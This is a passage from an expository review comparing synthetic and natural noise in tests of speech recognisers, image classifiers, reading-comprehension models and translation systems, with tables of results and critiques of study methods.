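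This control allowed Shah and colleagues to find specific weaknesses in Nvidia's Canary. Canary ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, which uses natural recordings, but fifth on Speech Robust Bench. It was much more sensitive than Whisper to echo and to changes in speed and pitch. Developers can act on such findings, for instance by adding echo to the training recordings.

The leaderboard counts all errors, while Shah and colleagues rank models by WER degradation. Canary could degrade more than Whisper and still make fewer errors, so its lower rank in their test may not support their conclusion that the test is more rigorous. Their average also includes effects such as tremolo and chorus, which hardly matter for dictation.

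### Opposite results for images

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers to see how well results on synthetic tests predict results on natural ones. For each test, they calculated effective robustness, which is how far a classifier's score exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's collection process, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy on distorted images and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

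The correlations were higher for neighbouring video frames. On ImageNet-Vid, they were 0.65 for distortions and 0.84 for adversarial attacks. The second figure is probably due largely to the adversarially trained models, which lose little accuracy between frames but are less accurate to begin with.

Gu and colleagues were more optimistic. They tested 24 models and concluded that colour changes and small shifts of the picture are good proxies for video frames. Taori and colleagues included many of the same distortions, so the correlations can be compared directly:

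| Distortion | Gu and colleagues, YouTube-BB frames | Taori and colleagues, YouTube-BB frames | Taori and colleagues, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.50 | 0.15 |
| Random pixel noise | 0.65 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Both studies took their frames from the same video collection, yet the distortions come out in almost the opposite order.

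Taori and colleagues think standard accuracy is the main reason for the correlation. A more accurate model is more likely to be right on both the next video frame and a picture with altered colours, so the two scores rise together even if handling colour changes doesn't help with video. Gu and colleagues' choice of models probably strengthened this effect. Half of their models had accuracies between 72.5% and 80.4%, and the other half, which had been trained on ImageNet first, had accuracies between 83.9% and 88.7%. Two such clusters can produce a high correlation even if there is none within either cluster.

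The studies also differ in their choice of models, frames and scoring. Taori and colleagues included only models with extra data or special training in the correlations. They used the frames that Shankar and colleagues had reviewed, and scored each model on its worst frame.

Someone choosing between ordinary classifiers could therefore use colour changes to predict which will do better on video, but standard accuracy would probably do about as well. Colour changes are a poor guide to whether special training has helped on video. One model in Taori and colleagues' collection was trained on pictures with altered saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1% when they changed the saturation, compared with 12% for a similar model without this training. Between video frames, its accuracy fell by 18% and the other model's by 19%.

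### The same questions with real and artificial errors

In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) compared natural and synthetic errors more closely by putting both into the same questions. They took 1,190 questions from SQuAD and left the accompanying paragraphs unchanged. For synthetic typing errors, a program replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key in about a quarter of the words. For natural errors, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they were typing, so they could not correct their mistakes.

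For synthetic translation errors, a program translated each question into German and back. The natural version started from a professional's German translation, which Google's translation program turned back into English. For speech, Google's recogniser transcribed the questions once from a synthetic voice and once from human readers. The table gives each model's F1 on the original questions and the points it lost on each version:

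| Model | Original F1 | Typing, synthetic | Typing, natural | Translation, synthetic | Translation, natural | Speech, synthetic | Speech, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 75.4 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 10.8 |

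The synthetic tests were bad at predicting the size of the loss. They exaggerated the harm from typing errors by a factor of about four or more, and underestimated the harm from speech recognition by more than half. They were better at comparing models. RoBERTa lost the least in all six columns, which its original score could not have predicted because BERT's was practically the same. The order of the other models sometimes changed between synthetic and natural errors. BiDAF had the second-smallest loss on synthetic translations and the largest on natural ones. This is only modest evidence that synthetic errors can identify the more robust model, because the comparison covers just four models, all from 2019 or earlier.

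Much of the exaggeration for typing comes from the program inserting more errors than people make. Its version of the questions had a WER of 23.9% against the originals, compared with 7.4% for the retyped version. BERT lost similar amounts per point of WER, 0.46 F1 points on the synthetic errors and 0.38 on the natural ones. RoBERTa lost 0.31 and 0.14, so the kind of error mattered too. A researcher could avoid most of this problem by having a few people retype a sample and setting the program to match their error rate.

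Speech is harder to adjust in this way. The recogniser's WER was 17% on the synthetic voice and 31% on human voices, but naturalness may not be the only reason for the gap. The synthetic voice had a US accent, for which the recogniser was optimised. The four people who read a smaller sample of questions had Indian, Russian or Scottish accents. If the readers in the main test had similar accents, accent explains part of the gap.

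Recognisers also usually leave out punctuation, and BERT lost 5.1 F1 points when Ravichander and colleagues removed it from the original questions. Missing punctuation, rather than misheard words, could therefore explain two thirds of BERT's loss on the synthetic voice. The translation results look reassuring because the language chosen was German. Losses were much larger on questions translated from Thai and Arabic, which no one could have predicted from a round trip through German.

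### Simulated rooms

To simulate a distant microphone, speech engineers use this formula:

y(t) = x(t) ∗ h(t) + n(t)

Here x is a clean recording, n is background noise, and h is the room's impulse response, which describes how a sharp click would sound at the microphone, including its echoes. The operation ∗, called convolution, adds a delayed and weakened copy of the speech for each echo. The result depends heavily on h, which engineers can measure by playing a test sound in the room or calculate from the room's dimensions.

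The organisers of CHiME-3, a competition that used both real and simulated noisy speech, warned that "caution is needed" in interpreting results on simulated data. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* quotes this warning and describes a careful attempt to make simulated data more realistic. Four people read 272 newspaper sentences in an apartment and again in a studio. The researchers measured an impulse response for every position where a reader had stood or sat, and used these to turn the studio recordings into simulated apartment recordings.

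The researchers tested six versions of a recogniser, from a very simple one to a neural network. With a single distant microphone, WER fell from 62.2% for the simplest version to 12.0% for the neural network on real recordings, and from 64.7% to 13.2% on simulated ones. The six versions ranked in the same order on both. Real and simulated WERs differed by about 6% on average in relative terms, and some of that difference must come from people reading a sentence differently the second time. When the researchers calculated the impulse responses instead of measuring them, the neural network's WER on simulated recordings was 15.3%, which made the gap from the real recordings almost three times as large.

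The matching order is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any speech test would rank a recogniser with a WER of 62% below one with a WER of 12%. Developers usually have to decide whether a difference of one or two points is real, and a simulation can mislead them about differences that small.

Rodomagoulakis and Maragos (2018), in *Improved Frequency Modulation Features for Multichannel Distant Speech Recognition*, used a larger collection from the same project, again with real and simulated versions of the same speakers and material. They improved a recogniser in two steps:

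| Version | WER, simulated | WER, real |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recogniser | 36.8% | 40.5% |
| With transformed sound features | 31.8% | 30.9% |
| Also adapted to each speaker | 24.3% | 29.5% |

The total improvement was similar, at 12.5 points on simulated speech and 11.0 on real speech. But adapting to the speaker improved recognition by 7.5 points on simulated speech and by only 1.4 on real speech. Rodomagoulakis and Maragos also gave the basic recogniser extra information about rapid changes in frequency. This lowered its WER by 1.7 points on real speech but raised it by 0.4 on simulated speech. A developer who tested only on simulated speech would have dropped the idea, although differences this small could be due to chance.

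### Prediction across recognisers

Speech Robust Bench contains both simulated noise and real recordings, so Shah and colleagues' published figures allow a rough test of whether degradation on one predicts degradation on the other. For the nine English models in their main table, the correlation between degradation from simulated background noise and degradation on distant recordings of meetings and dinner parties is 0.97. WER on clean speech is a much weaker predictor of degradation on those recordings, with a correlation of 0.66.

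The correlation between degradation on simulated noise and on distant-microphone speech is more likely to be high because some models cope better with everything unfamiliar than because the noise closely imitates a distant microphone. The correlation with degradation on accented speech is just as high (0.98), although Shah and colleagues chose clean recordings of accented speech. The wav2vec and HuBERT models did badly on noise, accents and distance, while Whisper's large and medium models did well on all three. Several of the nine models also come from the same families, so they are not independent cases.

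The kind of synthetic test also matters. A large wav2vec model had the smallest loss of the nine models under adversarial attacks tailored to each recording, but the largest on recordings from distant microphones.

The choice of recordings can matter as much as the noise added to them. For WildASR, Tay and colleagues inserted short bursts of noise between stretches of speech. This raised the average WER of seven recognisers from 4.1% to 6.7% on sentences read aloud in English, and from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversations. Simulated distance raised WER more on the read sentences (by 11.7 points) than on the conversations (by 6.1 points). A synthetic test based only on audiobooks could therefore mislead developers about which problem is most urgent.

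### Synthesised children's voices

A synthetic voice replaces the speaker as well as the recording conditions, so it can differ from real speech in more ways. Tay and colleagues used the speech synthesiser Qwen3-TTS to generate children's speech from the transcripts of real recordings. Whisper's word error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real children. The words were the same, so vocabulary can't explain the difference. Tay and colleagues found that the synthesiser imitated general features such as pitch but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children.

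The comparison covers one synthesiser, with figures for only one recogniser and one group of speakers. It shows that tests with synthetic voices can miss most of a problem, but it doesn't show whether they would rank recognisers correctly. In *NoiseQA*, such tests underestimated the loss in performance by more than half but still identified the most robust model.

### Training on artificial errors

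Belinkov and Bisk trained their translation system on text with various kinds of errors and then tested it on real misspellings. These are some of the BLEU scores for translation into English:

| Errors in the training text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Two letters swapped in each word | 16.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| One letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 16.9 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
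| Neighbouring keys and scrambled words | 18.7 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| Real misspellings | 36.0 | 34.6 | 21.6 |

Training on synthetic errors made hardly any difference, while training on real misspellings roughly doubled the scores. But the misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same tables. The share of test words the system had never seen was about as low as with clean text, so most of the misspellings must have appeared in its training data. It may have learned that particular misspellings stand for particular words, which would not help with new ones. Training on real misspellings also lowered the French score on clean text from 42.5 to 28.8.

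Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German misspellings to find out why synthetic errors had not helped. In 34%, the writer had spelled the word as it sounds, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and in 32%, letters were missing. Their synthetic errors included neither kind.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* describes an experiment on the same talks with similar lists of real misspellings, in which the programs also deleted and inserted letters. When 39% of the words in the German test were misspelled, training on these synthetic errors raised the BLEU score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss. The kind of synthetic error mattered. When the researchers left out one kind at a time, the score was only 15.0 without deletions but still 23.1 without swaps.

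It may not be the only reason this experiment succeeded and the earlier one failed, because the two also differed in other ways. The researchers left 60% of the training words untouched and generated new errors on every pass through the text, whereas Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word they could and reused the same altered text. The researchers also used a newer type of network.

The benefit is much smaller at realistic error rates. With 2.4% of the German words misspelled, training on synthetic errors added only 0.2 BLEU points, and it lowered the score on clean text by 0.7. In French, it added 1.2 points when 3.3% of the words were misspelled and 3.6 points when 13.5% were. Michel and Neubig found a rate close to 3.3% in French Reddit comments.

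### Why reading models seemed to benefit more

Wu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with reading comprehension. They retrained encoder models on SQuAD with added passages that had either real edits or changes to letters or words made by one of 13 programs. They then tested the models on the challenge sets made from Wikipedia edits. Training on synthetic examples generally helped the models handle real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. The smallest model, DistilBERT, gained the most.

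The choice of test questions casts doubt on these gains. The challenge questions were selected partly because these models failed on them with the new passages. A retrained model makes somewhat different mistakes, so it will tend to do better on the new passages and worse on the old ones, even if it has learned nothing about edits.

DistilBERT's scores fit this pattern. After retraining with real edits, its F1 on the first challenge set rose from 47.6 to 51.9 on the edited passages but fell from 70.5 to 63.4 on the originals. The gap shrank by about 11 points, and about 7 of those came from doing worse on the originals. RoBERTa-large got worse on both versions. To find out how much of the benefit is real, one could retrain the models on the ordinary data from a different random starting point, or test them on edited passages that weren't chosen because models had failed on them.

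Wu and colleagues note that their result differs from Belinkov and Bisk's but do not test why. The difference may come from the kind of synthetic error, an explanation that the experiment with deleted letters supports for translation. It may also come from the model, since encoder models learn from a great deal of general text before they see any questions, whereas Belinkov and Bisk trained their system only on translated talks. The larger gains for DistilBERT suggest that the model matters, but all the encoder models had this general training, so comparing them can't show what it contributes.

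The task may also matter. A translation system has to handle every misspelled word, while a reading model can ignore an edit that doesn't affect the answer. Neither study tests this, which would require using the same kind of model and the same errors in both tasks. The natural changes would also have to match, since a misspelling in every second word has little in common with an editor's rewording of a paragraph.

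For speech, the apartment recordings directly test how realistic synthetic training data must be. A neural network trained on speech with measured echoes had a WER of 12.0% on the real recordings, compared with 16.3% for the same kind of network trained with calculated echoes. However, the researchers measured the training echoes in the same apartment as the test recordings, although in a different position. Some of the 4.3-point advantage may therefore come from training on that room, and would disappear in other homes.
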